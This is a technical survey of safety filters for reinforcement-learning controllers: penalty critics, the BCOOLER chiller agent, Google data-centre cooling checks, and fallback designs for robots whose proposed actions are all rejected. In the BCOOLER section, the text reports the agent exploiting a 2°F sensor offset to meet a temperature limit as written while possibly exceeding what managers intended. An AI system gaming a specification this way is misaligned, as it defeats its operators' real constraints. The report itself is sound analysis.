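If the filter is in the policy, subtracting the penalty from the reward does not fix the gradient, because the learner still multiplies by g′(u). Earlier researchers instead added the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss. This term pulls a proposal of 8 up to the floor of 10, but has no effect once the proposal reaches the floor. It also depends only on the current step, so it does not account for whether an action will lead to more interventions later.

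Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a separate network that estimates the total of current and future penalties after a proposal. If h is the current penalty and γ is the discount factor, the network learns to predict

h + γ × (predicted penalties from the next proposal onwards).

The policy then follows the ordinary gradient minus the gradient of this prediction. The penalty critic takes the original proposal as its input, so its gradient does not pass through the projection. Because the critic also counts future interventions, its gradient can push the policy past the boundary into the interior of the feasible set.

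They tested these methods on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task with three obstacles, and an energy task in which the agent controls a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each method seven times per task. The table shows average TD3 returns, using the best of four penalty weights for methods that have one.

| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
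|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, and several of those runs failed to converge. Both remedies improved its performance on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better than the distance loss except in navigation. In that task, the shortest path runs close to the obstacles and the best safe action is usually on the boundary, so a method that stops there is at no disadvantage.

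Markgraf and colleagues conclude that, with TD3, at least one of the two remedies always matched or beat the penalised environment. The comparison somewhat favours the policy side, which had two methods to the environment side's one, each with four weights. On the quadrotor, the penalised environment still had the highest average.

The results also qualify the earlier finding that penalties help. In the environment arrangement, even the best penalty weight made TD3 worse on the pendulum and the energy task. For A2C in navigation, the smallest weight lowered the return from −19.5 to −22.0, and the largest lowered it to −56.1. Exploration around an action on the boundary keeps triggering the filter, so a heavy penalty can drive the policy away from the best route. Even so, the filter intervened about 100 times per episode with the heaviest penalty, compared with 57 without one.

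As the theory predicts, A2C without remedies produced identical results in both arrangements on all four tasks. On the pendulum, its return averaged −177 and the filter intervened about 170 times per episode, which suggests that exploration alone did not bring its proposals back into the feasible set. Adding the distance loss raised the return to about −7.

Differentiating through the projection slows training. With TD3, training took about 3.6 times as long in the navigation task and up to 12.5 times as long in the energy task as it did with the filter in the environment. Markgraf and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the environment arrangement, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find, and using the policy arrangement with a remedy where better performance justifies the extra computation.

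*FAITH* (2026) keeps the filter in the environment and uses no penalty. It trains the policy with PPO on the proposed actions, while separate networks learn the filter and a backup controller from stored experience. The policy can then optimize reward alone and adapt to the filter's interventions. But the stored experience includes unsafe steps, so the method lacks the training-time guarantee that Krasowski and colleagues obtained from a verified set of safe states.

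## Cooling commercial buildings within operating limits

The quadrotor's check could guarantee safety because its model covered every disturbance within the assumed limits. Operators of large buildings rarely have such a model. They know which settings the equipment accepts, but they can only forecast how warm the cooling water will be in a quarter of an hour. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to respect limits on both the settings and the water temperature. The agent excludes forbidden settings as it builds its list of possible actions, then filters the list using forecasts. The team, from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a provider of building-management systems, tested the agent on a university campus and in a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

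### The plant and its existing controller

At each site, a chiller plant sends cold water to the buildings, where it absorbs heat from the indoor air and returns warmer. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move the heat into a second loop of water. Cooling towers release that heat outdoors, mainly by evaporation. In cold weather, some plants can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors.

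A rule-based controller called the Sequence of Operations normally runs the plant. It determines which machines to switch on and gives them setpoints, which are targets such as a water temperature of 44°F. Each machine's own controller then adjusts the machine toward its target. Engineers write the rules from experience and basic physics, but it is hard to write rules that stay efficient in all weather and at all levels of demand.

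The agent, BCOOLER, chooses the setpoints instead and leaves the machines' own controllers in place. Every five minutes, it reads 50 measurements and picks values for 12 settings, including the water temperature for each of three chillers, the temperature for the cooling towers, the water flow and the number of pumps. The reward is the negative of the plant's energy use.

The settings affect each other. Running the cooling towers harder uses more power, but it sends colder water to the chillers, which then use less. The Sequence of Operations kept this water at a fixed temperature, whereas the agent often chose a lower one and reduced the plant's total power use.

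Luo and colleagues wrote separate rules to decide how many chillers to run, rather than leaving the decision to the agent. A chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the decision requires looking two hours ahead, but the agent's forecasts cover only 15 minutes.

### From ten million combinations to one

Seven of the 12 settings are continuous, and the other five are numbers of machines. With four values for each continuous setting, the full list has

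4⁷ × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 ≈ 7.1 million

combinations, or around 10 million in the team's rounded figure. The engineers and facility managers had specified 59 limits on the settings. The program applies these while it builds the list, one setting at a time.

Suppose one rule requires a separate pump for every running chiller. A partial combination with three chillers and one pump already breaks the rule, so the program drops it without trying values for the other ten settings. That test removes about 590,000 complete combinations. After the program applies all the limits, about 100,000 combinations remain.

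This pruning excludes invalid actions, as a mask would, but without testing every action. If the program instead drew complete combinations at random and rejected the invalid ones, only about one in 100 would pass, so it would need about 10 million draws to get a list of the same length. The difference matters because the agent has one minute to make each decision.

The program draws values for the continuous settings at random, most of them close to the current setting and a few further away, so the agent can make fine adjustments and still make large changes when needed. If N combinations remain and N is more than 100,000, the program keeps each with probability 100,000/N.

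Ten neural networks then make forecasts for every remaining candidate. They predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the most extreme value of 24 sensor readings that have limits. For a ceiling they predict the highest value, and for a floor the lowest. If the ten forecasts have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, a candidate passes a ceiling of u when

μ + σ ≤ u.

For a floor of l, the condition is μ − σ ≥ l. The table shows five invented candidates for a plant whose water must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C).

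| Candidate | Water temperature, μ and σ (°F) | μ + σ | Result | Power, mean and standard deviation (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.8, 0.3 | 44.1 | Passes | 410, 10 |
| B | 44.5, 0.4 | 44.9 | Passes | 395, 10 |
| C | 44.6, 0.7 | 45.3 | Fails | 380, 15 |
| D | 45.4, 0.2 | 45.6 | Fails | 370, 10 |
| E | 44.2, 0.3 | 44.5 | Passes | 390, 30 |

Candidate C fails even though its average forecast is below the limit, because the networks disagree too much about it.

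In 95% of decisions, the agent picks the surviving action with the lowest predicted power plus one standard deviation. Here that is B, at 405 kW, compared with 420 kW for both A and E. In the other 5%, or about 14 decisions a day, the agent explores. It subtracts the standard deviation instead and chooses at random, with higher probabilities for lower values. This favours E, at 360 kW, because its power use is uncertain and might turn out to be low.

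Luo and colleagues chose this search because they thought it would be hard to train a policy network whose outputs met all the limits. With this search, there is also no need to choose which probabilities to use in a policy-gradient update, since the agent has no policy network to update. The agent learns to predict the results of the settings it sends, and the discarded candidates only use computing time.

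### Limits on settings and limits on readings

The program can guarantee a limit on a setting because it checks the setting before sending it. If a chiller's setpoint must be at least 40°F, the program never sends 39°F. It can't guarantee that the equipment reaches the setting, since a chiller set to 44°F may deliver warmer water when it is already running at full capacity. The guarantee also depends on correct inputs, and at the first site the team found sensors whose units differed from those used to define the limits.

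Future water temperature also depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and how the machines respond, so the filter enforces a limit on it only if the forecasts are right. Some limits were complicated. One temperature ceiling depended on six other values, some measured and some chosen by the facility manager.

The margin of one standard deviation offers limited protection. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, a candidate that barely passed would still break its limit 16% of the time. The standard deviation also captures only how much the ten networks disagree, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

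Early on, the networks learned to predict from the measurements, often without using the settings at all, because the Sequence of Operations had used many of the same settings throughout the historical data. A network that doesn't use the settings gives every candidate the same forecast, so the filter would pass all of them or none.

Luo and colleagues responded by giving each group of forecasts only the inputs it needed. They also tested the networks against a few dozen known relationships, such as the extra energy that two chillers use when one would be enough. They trained the networks only on data from the agent's own operation, although the Sequence of Operations had produced about ten times as much data.

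If the filter wrongly passes a candidate, a reading may exceed its limit. This was not necessarily serious, because the managers tolerated small violations, but the agent's search makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose 50,000 candidates would break the limit on water temperature and the filter wrongly passes one in 1,000 of them. Fifty bad candidates remain, and because warmer water usually takes less power to produce, one of them could easily have the lowest predicted power on the list.

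If the filter wrongly rejects a candidate, the plant may use more energy than necessary. This error is harder to discover because the agent never tries the setting, so it gets no reading that could prove the forecast wrong. Exploration does not help directly, because the agent explores only among candidates that have passed. But the networks retrain every day, so results from similar settings may eventually correct the forecast.

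Wrongful rejections also add up across limits. If each of the 24 forecasts wrongly rejected 2% of good candidates, and the errors were independent, the filter would discard 38% of the good candidates.

### When no candidate is left

If the list is empty, control returns to the Sequence of Operations. This happened in some of the live decisions, and the team traced the cause to conflicting limits. The facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to write down every rule exactly. The team worked with Trane to find out which limits were necessary and relaxed others.

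When limits on settings conflict, no combination satisfies them all, so the feasible set is empty. An empty list after the forecast filter is weaker evidence that no good combination exists, because the forecasts may be too pessimistic or the program may have missed a good value between two points on its grid. The cap on the list can also remove every good candidate. Suppose a million combinations satisfy the limits on settings, and five of them would also pass the forecast filter. If the cap keeps each combination with probability 0.1, there is a 59% chance that it removes all five.

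The Sequence of Operations came with no proof that it would respect the limits, unlike the fail-safe controllers in some robots. It sometimes violated the limits on readings too. Luo and colleagues regularly compared its decisions with the agent's, and several times found it taking actions that the agent's limits ruled out. As the fallback, it could therefore carry out a setting that the agent had just rejected. This is less of a concern because the team decided in those cases that the limits were too strict.

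Control also returned to the Sequence of Operations if the agent violated a limit by more than the tolerated amount. Either the team or Trane could switch the agent off, and after a manual shutdown Trane had to flip a switch before the agent could take over again. The building-management system ran its own safety checks on every recommendation and could change the settings before passing them to the equipment.

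### Live tests at two sites

Each test lasted three months, in a season between warm and cool weather. The agent and the Sequence of Operations controlled the plant on alternate days, so both ran in similar weather and on every day of the week. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

The agent reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists as the campus and the commercial building, respectively. Luo and colleagues published detailed results on the limits for one site, where the agent respected them most of the time, about as often as the Sequence of Operations did. Both controllers violated some limits that the team had initially set too tight.

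The Sequence of Operations was a fairly demanding baseline, since engineers had tuned it before the tests began. But the agent saved less in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines run close to full capacity and it has little choice of action. A test covering a whole summer might therefore have found a smaller saving.

Savings grew during the test, possibly because the agent had more data, the team fixed software faults or the weather became cooler. The tests cannot separate these explanations. They also do not show how much the pruning or the forecast filter contributed, because the team had no time to run versions without them.

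Most of the operational problems concerned data. Some sensors got stuck on one value, jumped or gave impossible readings. Others drifted slowly until someone recalibrated them, which abruptly changed the relationship the networks had learned. Dirt made the chillers less efficient over months, and cleaning reversed the loss at once. With only about 300 new data points a day, the networks had little to learn from after each change.

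In one case, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the upper limit was 45°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would read 45°F. This saved energy and met the limit as written, but if the main sensor was the faulty one, the water was warmer than the managers had intended.

### Two checks in Google's data centres

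The agent grew out of an earlier system for cooling Google's data centres. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a program that recommended settings to human operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predicted how possible combinations of settings would affect future energy use.

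The system had billions of possible actions and eliminated those in which it had low confidence. This filter limits how far the system may go beyond its experience, so it can reject an unfamiliar setting even if that setting would keep every temperature within its limits. Luo and colleagues used uncertainty less strictly, since it could remove a candidate only if it concerned a reading subject to a limit. A candidate with uncertain power use remained available and could be more attractive during exploration.

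Google's system also had two-layer verification. The program in the cloud checked its chosen settings against safety limits that the operators had defined. The local control system at the data centre then checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could return to the on-site rules at any time, and the system switched to them automatically if it violated a safety limit.

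*Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities*, a Google patent application (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022), describes how such a local check can work. Each setting must be within an acceptable range. If the site may run at most ten cooling towers and ten are already on, the controller rejects a recommendation to turn on another. It can also reject settings that change too quickly or vary too much between recommendations, or reject all recommendations while a sensor reading is out of range. A regular signal confirms that the cloud program is still connected.

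If a check fails, the local controller can hold the last good settings and then switch to its default rules. It does not request another proposal. This is a rejection filter with one draw and a fallback, in the terms used for the price example. A patent application covers possible designs, so Google's data centres may not have used every part of this design.

The local check uses simple rules and current readings, so it works even if the cloud program crashes or its forecasts are badly wrong. But it can accept a combination of settings that are each within range but together will overheat the servers an hour later. Rejecting that combination in advance requires a forecast, so the local check does not make up for every error in the cloud program's check.

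Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of around 30%, up from 12% when direct control began nine months earlier. They had deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings. The 30% was measured against the data centres' historical performance, so it isn't directly comparable with the 9% and 13% from tests that alternated controllers day by day.

### Was it reinforcement learning?

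Rawat does not count Google's data-centre cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control, which forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. In their announcement, Gamble and Gao describe the system in much the same way and never use the term "reinforcement learning".

Other documents from the companies suggest that the data centre system did use reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues call their own method reinforcement learning and describe its core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), an earlier DeepMind patent, describes models that are trained by supervised learning, which fits predictions to known answers, but that also contain "a reinforcement learning loop" with delayed rewards.

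The term "reinforcement learning" covers different methods even within Google. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) apply it to a separate system that learned to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of exploration. Their title instead names model-predictive control, a standard method that repeatedly plans ahead with a model.

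The disagreement over whether the 2018 system used reinforcement learning is partly about definitions. The system probably qualifies if the term covers any program that predicts the results of actions, picks the best and retrains on what happens. A stricter definition might require the program to learn the long-term value of its actions, and the public descriptions do not make clear whether the 2018 system did. The filters would work the same way under either definition, since they need only a forecast and a limit.

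### Later deployments

According to Data Center Knowledge's *Alums From Google's DeepMind Want to Bring AI Energy Controls*, Google kept using DeepMind's algorithms in its data centres and began to offer a similar service to its cloud customers. Former DeepMind employees founded a company, Phaidra, to control industrial cooling.

Meta has used reinforcement learning to adjust the airflow in its data centres since 2021. Most of the centres must stay between 65°F and 85°F, with a relative humidity between 13% and 80%. The agent trains in a simulator, where its mistakes cannot overheat real servers. Meta reported in *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) that the method had reduced supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% in one pilot region.

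Results from a simulator do not always carry over to real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compared an agent with a rule-based controller. In a 90-day simulation, the agent cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In three days of real operation, costs were 8.6 cents with the agent and 8.3 with the rules, though three days is too short to settle which controller is cheaper. The agent also kept the supply further from its required temperature, with a deviation measure of 3.5 degrees compared with 1.1 for the rules, although it had done slightly better than the rules in simulation.

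*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) studies an Australian university whose chillers should not run below a certain share of their capacity. The reinforcement learning agent produced about 10% more cooling per unit of electricity than a rule-based controller, but it broke this floor more often, for short periods when demand was very low. At such times, even one chiller may have too little work to stay above the floor. If the rule-based controller faced the same demand, that cannot explain all the extra violations, so some were probably avoidable.

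Energy savings can also be misleading if a controller achieves them by making people less comfortable. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested both methods on home heating and cooling. Predictive control did better when the comparison accounted for the comfort each method provided.

The wider evidence has similar weaknesses. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on tests in real buildings. They judged that 71% used methods that could give unreliable estimates of performance. In the remaining papers, cost savings averaged 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes. The savings Luo and colleagues measured are therefore plausible, though they measured energy rather than cost. Only 13 of the 104 papers reported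 the costs of installing, running and maintaining the new controllers or discussed related challenges. Those costs could be substantial for a system like BCOOLER, which needed engineers to revise its limits, clean its data and write rules for its chillers.

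## Robots whose every proposed action is rejected

When no candidate setting passed BCOOLER's filter, the cooling plant went back to its old controller, which was possible because a plant changes slowly. But if a filter rejects every movement a walking robot proposes, the robot is still in mid-stride and its motors still need a command. Sending no command also affects how a robot moves, since a drone with its rotors off falls and an arm without torque sags. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what the robot does when the filter rejects every action.

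The right response depends on why the check rejected every action. Suppose a cart is driving towards a wall. At each step it picks a whole-number speed within 1 of its current speed, then moves that many metres. It is 10 metres from the wall at a speed of 4, so it can choose 3, 4 or 5. If it brakes as hard as it can from speed v, it covers (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 metres before it stops. The check passes a speed only if the cart could still stop in time after moving at that speed for one step.

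| New speed | Metres left after the step | Metres needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Fails |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Passes |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | Passes |

All of the cart's proposals could fail for three reasons:

- **Too few samples.** If the policy proposes 5 with probability 0.9 and the filter allows five draws, all five fail 59% of the time. More draws would help, and so would testing the three speeds one by one.
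- **An over-cautious check.** Suppose fog makes the distance sensor less precise, and the check responds by demanding five spare metres. Now 3 and 4 fail as well, although both are safe. More draws would not help, but a more exact check might.
- **An empty feasible set.** If the cart is 5 metres from the wall at a speed of 5, it will crash whatever it does. Braking hard only reduces the speed at impact.

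A robot that needs a new command every 20 milliseconds rarely has time to work out which of these has happened. If it has an action known to be safe, it doesn't need to, because that action solves the problem in the first two cases. In the third case there is no such action, so most designs are meant to keep the robot from ever reaching that situation.

### Why a safe action can persist

As described earlier, Krasowski and colleagues let an action pass only if every state it can lead to is verified, meaning that the state is safe and has a passing action of its own. A robot that starts in a verified state and takes a passing action reaches another verified state, so by induction it never runs out of safe actions. If the episode has a fixed end, the last state only has to be safe, because the robot doesn't have to act again.

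The definition refers to itself, so someone has to find a set of states that satisfies it. For the cart, these are the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v(v−1)/2. Slowing to v−1 uses up v−1 metres, which leaves at least

v(v−1)/2 − (v−1) = (v−1)(v−2)/2,

exactly the stopping distance from the new speed. Braking therefore always passes. A check that looked only one step ahead would also allow a speed of 5 in the table, since the cart would still be 5 metres from the wall. Two steps later it would crash, however hard it braked.

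In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) let the safe set change over time. Every allowed action must lead into the set of states that the safety controller covers at the next step. This version can handle a moving obstacle if the designer knows in advance where the obstacle will go.

The argument fails if the robot starts in an unverified state or a push knocks it into one. It also fails if the model leaves something out, such as a wet floor that doubles the stopping distance or a person who steps in front of the cart after the check. Some designers account for people's behaviour by weakening the requirement to exclude collisions that someone else makes inevitable.

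A check that is usually right can still accept an unsafe action over many steps. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calibrated learned filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. In their data, 16.8% of randomly chosen actions were unsafe. If a robot proposed unsafe actions at that rate, and proposals and filter errors were independent, the filter would have an 18% chance of accepting at least one unsafe action in 60 steps.

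Even when the induction holds, it shows only that a safe action exists. A sampler with a capped number of tries may fail to find one, so most fallback designs keep a specific safe action ready.

### What to execute instead

The mildest fallback is to use the policy's next choice. In a 2018 shield by Alshiekh and colleagues, summarised by Krasowski and colleagues, the agent submits several actions in order of preference, and the shield executes the highest-ranked one that passes. If the cart submits 5, 4 and 3, and 5 fails, the shield picks 4 if it passes. If every action fails, the shield draws a random one from the safe set. Either way, the executed action has passed the check, but the shield needs a list of safe actions for every state. The time needed to build the underlying model grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits only small problems.

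In 2021, Shao and colleagues designed a fallback for continuous actions, where no such list exists. Their program draws new actions at random near the rejected one and executes the closest one that passes. If none passes, a fail-safe controller takes over. The search approximates projection without solving an optimisation problem, and it works well when the proposed action was only slightly unsafe. If the nearest safe action is far away, all the draws will miss it and the robot will depend on the fail-safe controller.

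A robot can also continue its last verified plan. In some forms of model-predictive control, the program looks for a sequence of actions that ends in a set of states where a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The robot executes the first action and stores the rest. Suppose the cart chooses 4 and stores 3, 2, 1, 0. If the program finds no new plan at the next step, the cart follows the stored one and stops exactly at the wall. The program verified this plan only for the conditions known at the time. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the safety guarantee when obstacles move, because the final safe set can then change before the robot reaches it.

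A backup policy is more flexible than a stored plan because it reacts to the current state. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup, and accepts the proposal only if the whole run stays safe. Mootz and colleagues give a short proof that using the backup is then always safe. Suppose the backup can avoid failure for H steps from the current state and end in a set of safe states that it never leaves. After one backup step, H−1 steps remain, and one more step inside the final set brings the total back to H, so the backup still works from the robot's new state.

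This design is practical for complicated robots because it needs no map of all verified states. Its weakness is that it checks every proposed action against a single backup maneuver. If the backup can only brake, the filter rejects an approach to an obstacle even when the robot could easily steer around it.

All of these substitutes can be safe and still fail to get the robot to its goal. Jin and colleagues point out that a robot with a random or fixed replacement may swing back and forth at the edge of the safe region or get stuck. Their shield therefore looks for the safe action with the best consequences. When the policy is not verified for the next few steps, the shield simulates many short runs with the safety rules switched on and updates a temporary copy of the agent's value estimates, which the agent then uses to choose an action. In small grid worlds, even a short look ahead could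 be enough to find the best route. If the chosen action is still unsafe, the ordinary safety controller replaces it, so mistakes in the simulation can delay the robot but not make it unsafe.

### The least risky action

When no action passes and no backup applies, a controller can still choose the action that looks least dangerous. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for insulin doses and simulated navigation. Its program predicts the risk that each possible action will soon cause a violation. It discards actions whose risk is above a threshold and picks the most valuable of the rest. If none is left, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

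Suppose the threshold is 10%, and the predicted risks of dangerously low blood sugar are 18% for no insulin, 25% for one unit and 40% for two. The program gives no insulin, at nearly twice the permitted risk. Even that is unsafe because earlier doses are still lowering blood sugar. Giving none is a reasonable choice in a bad situation, but the rule does not enforce the floor.

In a 14-day test on simulated patients, the method kept blood sugar in the target range 82.0% of the time for adults and 71.6% for adolescents, more than any alternative. Some other methods caused less low blood sugar but more high blood sugar. These figures cover every decision the controller made, so they don't show how well the least-risk rule works. The rule may work poorly because situations in which every action looks dangerous are probably rare in the training data, and predictions there may be inaccurate.

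*FAITH*, introduced earlier for training a policy through a learned filter, minimises predicted peak harm rather than the chance of a violation. For a robot near a person, peak harm is the furthest that any part of the robot will enter the protected space. This criterion favours an action with a 30% chance of intruding by one centimetre over one with a 20% chance of intruding by 30 centimetres, even though the second is less likely to cause a violation.

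The filter is a neural network trained to minimise the sum of two terms: the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, and λ times the predicted harm above the acceptance limit. If some action is acceptable, a large λ pushes the network towards the acceptable action nearest the proposed one. If none is, the harm term dominates. Let D be the greatest distance between any two actions. Switching to the least harmful action adds at most D² to the distance term, so an exact minimiser's predicted harm is within D²/λ of the lowest possible. For one motor command between −1 and 1, D² is 4, so a λ of 100 gives a gap of at most 0.04. This bound covers only predicted harm, and the prediction may be wrong.

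In a simple test, a point mass with limited acceleration had to stay between two boundaries. A violation was unavoidable from 350 of the 4,096 random starts. From these, the learned filter overshot the boundary by 0.15 on average, the same as the mathematically optimal controller.

In a harder test, a push sent a simulated humanoid with 29 joints towards a protected area. Falling counted as safe if the robot fell away from the area. The learned filter avoided intrusions in 85.5% of trials, compared with 84.5% for the best conventional filter, a difference that could be due to chance. In trials where every method failed, peak harm averaged 0.153 with the learned filter, 0.165 to 0.175 with the conventional ones and 0.253 with no filter. The robot achieved this partly by giving up its balance, which lowered its task reward from about 116 to 80. In a demonstration without statistics, a real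 humanoid also fell away from a row of boxes after a hard push.

### Stop, recover, replan, ask

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that combines several responses in a fallback ladder. A policy, a planner and a library of skills propose up to 16 short movements. A learned model ranks them by expected progress and risk, and eight fixed checks remove any that break a limit. If none are left, the robot has four fallback steps available.

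The robot brakes to a stop. Engineers verify the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in which the robot is meant to operate. One of the eight checks keeps braking available by rejecting any movement that would leave the robot moving too fast, or too close to an obstacle, to stop. This is the same rule as the cart's. The verification holds as long as the model of the robot and its surroundings is right.

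In the **recover** step, the robot reverses its recent movements until it returns to a state where at least one candidate passed. As defined, this step includes no new check. The space behind the robot was free a moment ago, but someone may have walked into it since, and some movements cannot be reversed at all. A designer could address this by running the reverse movement through the same eight checks.

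The system can replan by generating more candidates, making them more varied and planning less far ahead. Every new candidate goes through the checks, so the robot only executes candidates that have passed. Replanning can fix a shortage of samples, and a shorter movement may also pass an over-cautious check. On the robot's own computer, a decision among 16 candidates takes 590 milliseconds, including 31 for each candidate, so 16 more would add about half a second, which is acceptable for a robot that has already stopped.

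The robot can ask a human operator to take over by remote control. The operator may understand a situation that the model does not cover, but the ladder doesn't require the operator's commands to pass the checks. The operator also needs time to respond, so this step works only if the robot can wait safely.

Zhong and colleagues specify that the robot tries the steps in order until one succeeds. Taken literally, the robot would never get past the first step, braking, because braking is supposed to be always available. They presumably mean that the robot stops first and then uses the other steps to get moving again. The steps also don't cover states in which braking is unsafe, such as when a push has already thrown a humanoid off balance. A least-harm rule could cover those states.

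### Prescribed and learned backups

An engineer can specify braking by hand as a backup. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) uses it in a filter for a four-legged robot that has to cross a room full of obstacles. The robot measures distances in 120 directions. For each proposed command, the filter predicts how the robot would brake to a stop and checks its clearance from every measured point at 20 moments as it stops, for a total of 2,400 checks. The filter then corrects the command as little as possible.

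The table shows how often the robot reached its goal with this filter and with a similar one that checks only current clearances. Each filter was active during both training and testing.

| Test | Current clearance only | Room to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training maps | 90.1% | 99.7% |
| New maps, small change | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| New maps, medium change | 48.4% | 88.6% |
| New maps, large change | 33.8% | 61.4% |
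| Real robot, first layout | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Real robot, second layout | 16.7% | 76.7% |

The policy itself also learned to leave room for stopping. With the filter switched off on the training maps, this policy's success rate fell only from 99.7% to 95.1%, while the success rate of the policy trained with the simpler filter fell from 90.1% to 76.6%.

On the hardest maps, the robot fell, hit an obstacle or touched the outer wall in 38.6% of runs, despite the guaranteed stop. The proof covers a simplified model that moves in a plane and updates continuously, whereas a real or realistically simulated robot has legs that can slip and a controller that updates ten times a second. The proof also covers the braking path only at the 20 chosen moments.

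For some robots, a good backup is hard to write by hand, so it has to be learned. A learned backup can recover from more situations than simple braking, but it usually lacks a proof of safety. It also needs training data from the states in which it would take over, so *FAITH* occasionally gives its backup policy control of the robot during training. Without these periods of backup control, the point mass stayed safe from 84% of the starting states where safety was possible, down from 100%, and results varied widely between runs. In a simulated driving task, safety fell from 100% to 97.7%.

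### Training with the filter that will be used

The experiments also test whether a policy should train with the filter it will have later. The cleanest comparison is in *FAITH*, where one version of the policy trained without the filter's corrections. Training this way lowered the policy's return in the driving task from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs from 100% to 98.4%.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question in a contest between two four-legged robots. In one version, an attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The filter's backup policy learned by playing against an opponent that tried to make it fail. During the contest, the filter searches near each unsafe proposal for an action that is safe according to its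 learned estimate, and uses the backup if it finds none.

The paper's own policy, S2C, was trained with this filter. Four rival policies were trained without it, using other ways to discourage violations, and played both with and without it. The table shows results for the attack-and-defence game.

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added |
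|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Violation budget | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| S2C | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

Adding the filter after training made three of the four rivals safer but made three of them win less often. In a second game, where both robots attack, the filter made all four safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. With the filter, one of them was safe in slightly more games than S2C (91.5% against 90.0%) but won only 44.6% of its games, compared with 76.5% for S2C.

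Wu and colleagues explain that the rivals had not learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them. This is plausible, but the rivals also had different training goals, so the contest cannot separate the filter's effect from that of the goals. Real robots then played ten rounds in each role against a human. S2C scored in seven rounds as attacker and successfully defended the line in seven as defender, more than any rival, though the rivals played without the filter.

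### How many safe actions a filter refuses

An over-cautious filter causes no violations, so ordinary safety statistics do not reveal it. Mootz and colleagues developed a way to measure over-caution in filters that rely on a world model. This is a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change. If the compression drops an obstacle, the filter cannot tell a safe scene from an unsafe one. It must then accept or refuse both, and it refuses both if its limit on errors is strict.

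Recorded actions are grouped into cells, each containing actions with similar latents and similar commands. The **overlap** is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe action. If 40 of 100 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe action must refuse every cell that contains one, so it refuses at least those 40 safe actions. The overlap depends on cell size, so overlaps are comparable only between latents divided into cells in the same way.

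In one experiment, a ball had to reach a goal in a simulated maze with a block that only the camera could detect. The experiment compared safety filters built on three latents: one from the world model that planned the ball's route, one from a world model that also learned to predict safety, and one from a separate network trained only on safety. Each filter's threshold was set using 598 unsafe actions held out from training, so that it would accept about 2% of new unsafe actions. When a filter rejected an action, the ball braked.

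| Filter's latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Runs that stalled | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| Planning model | 96–97% | 30% | 61% | 39% | 4% |
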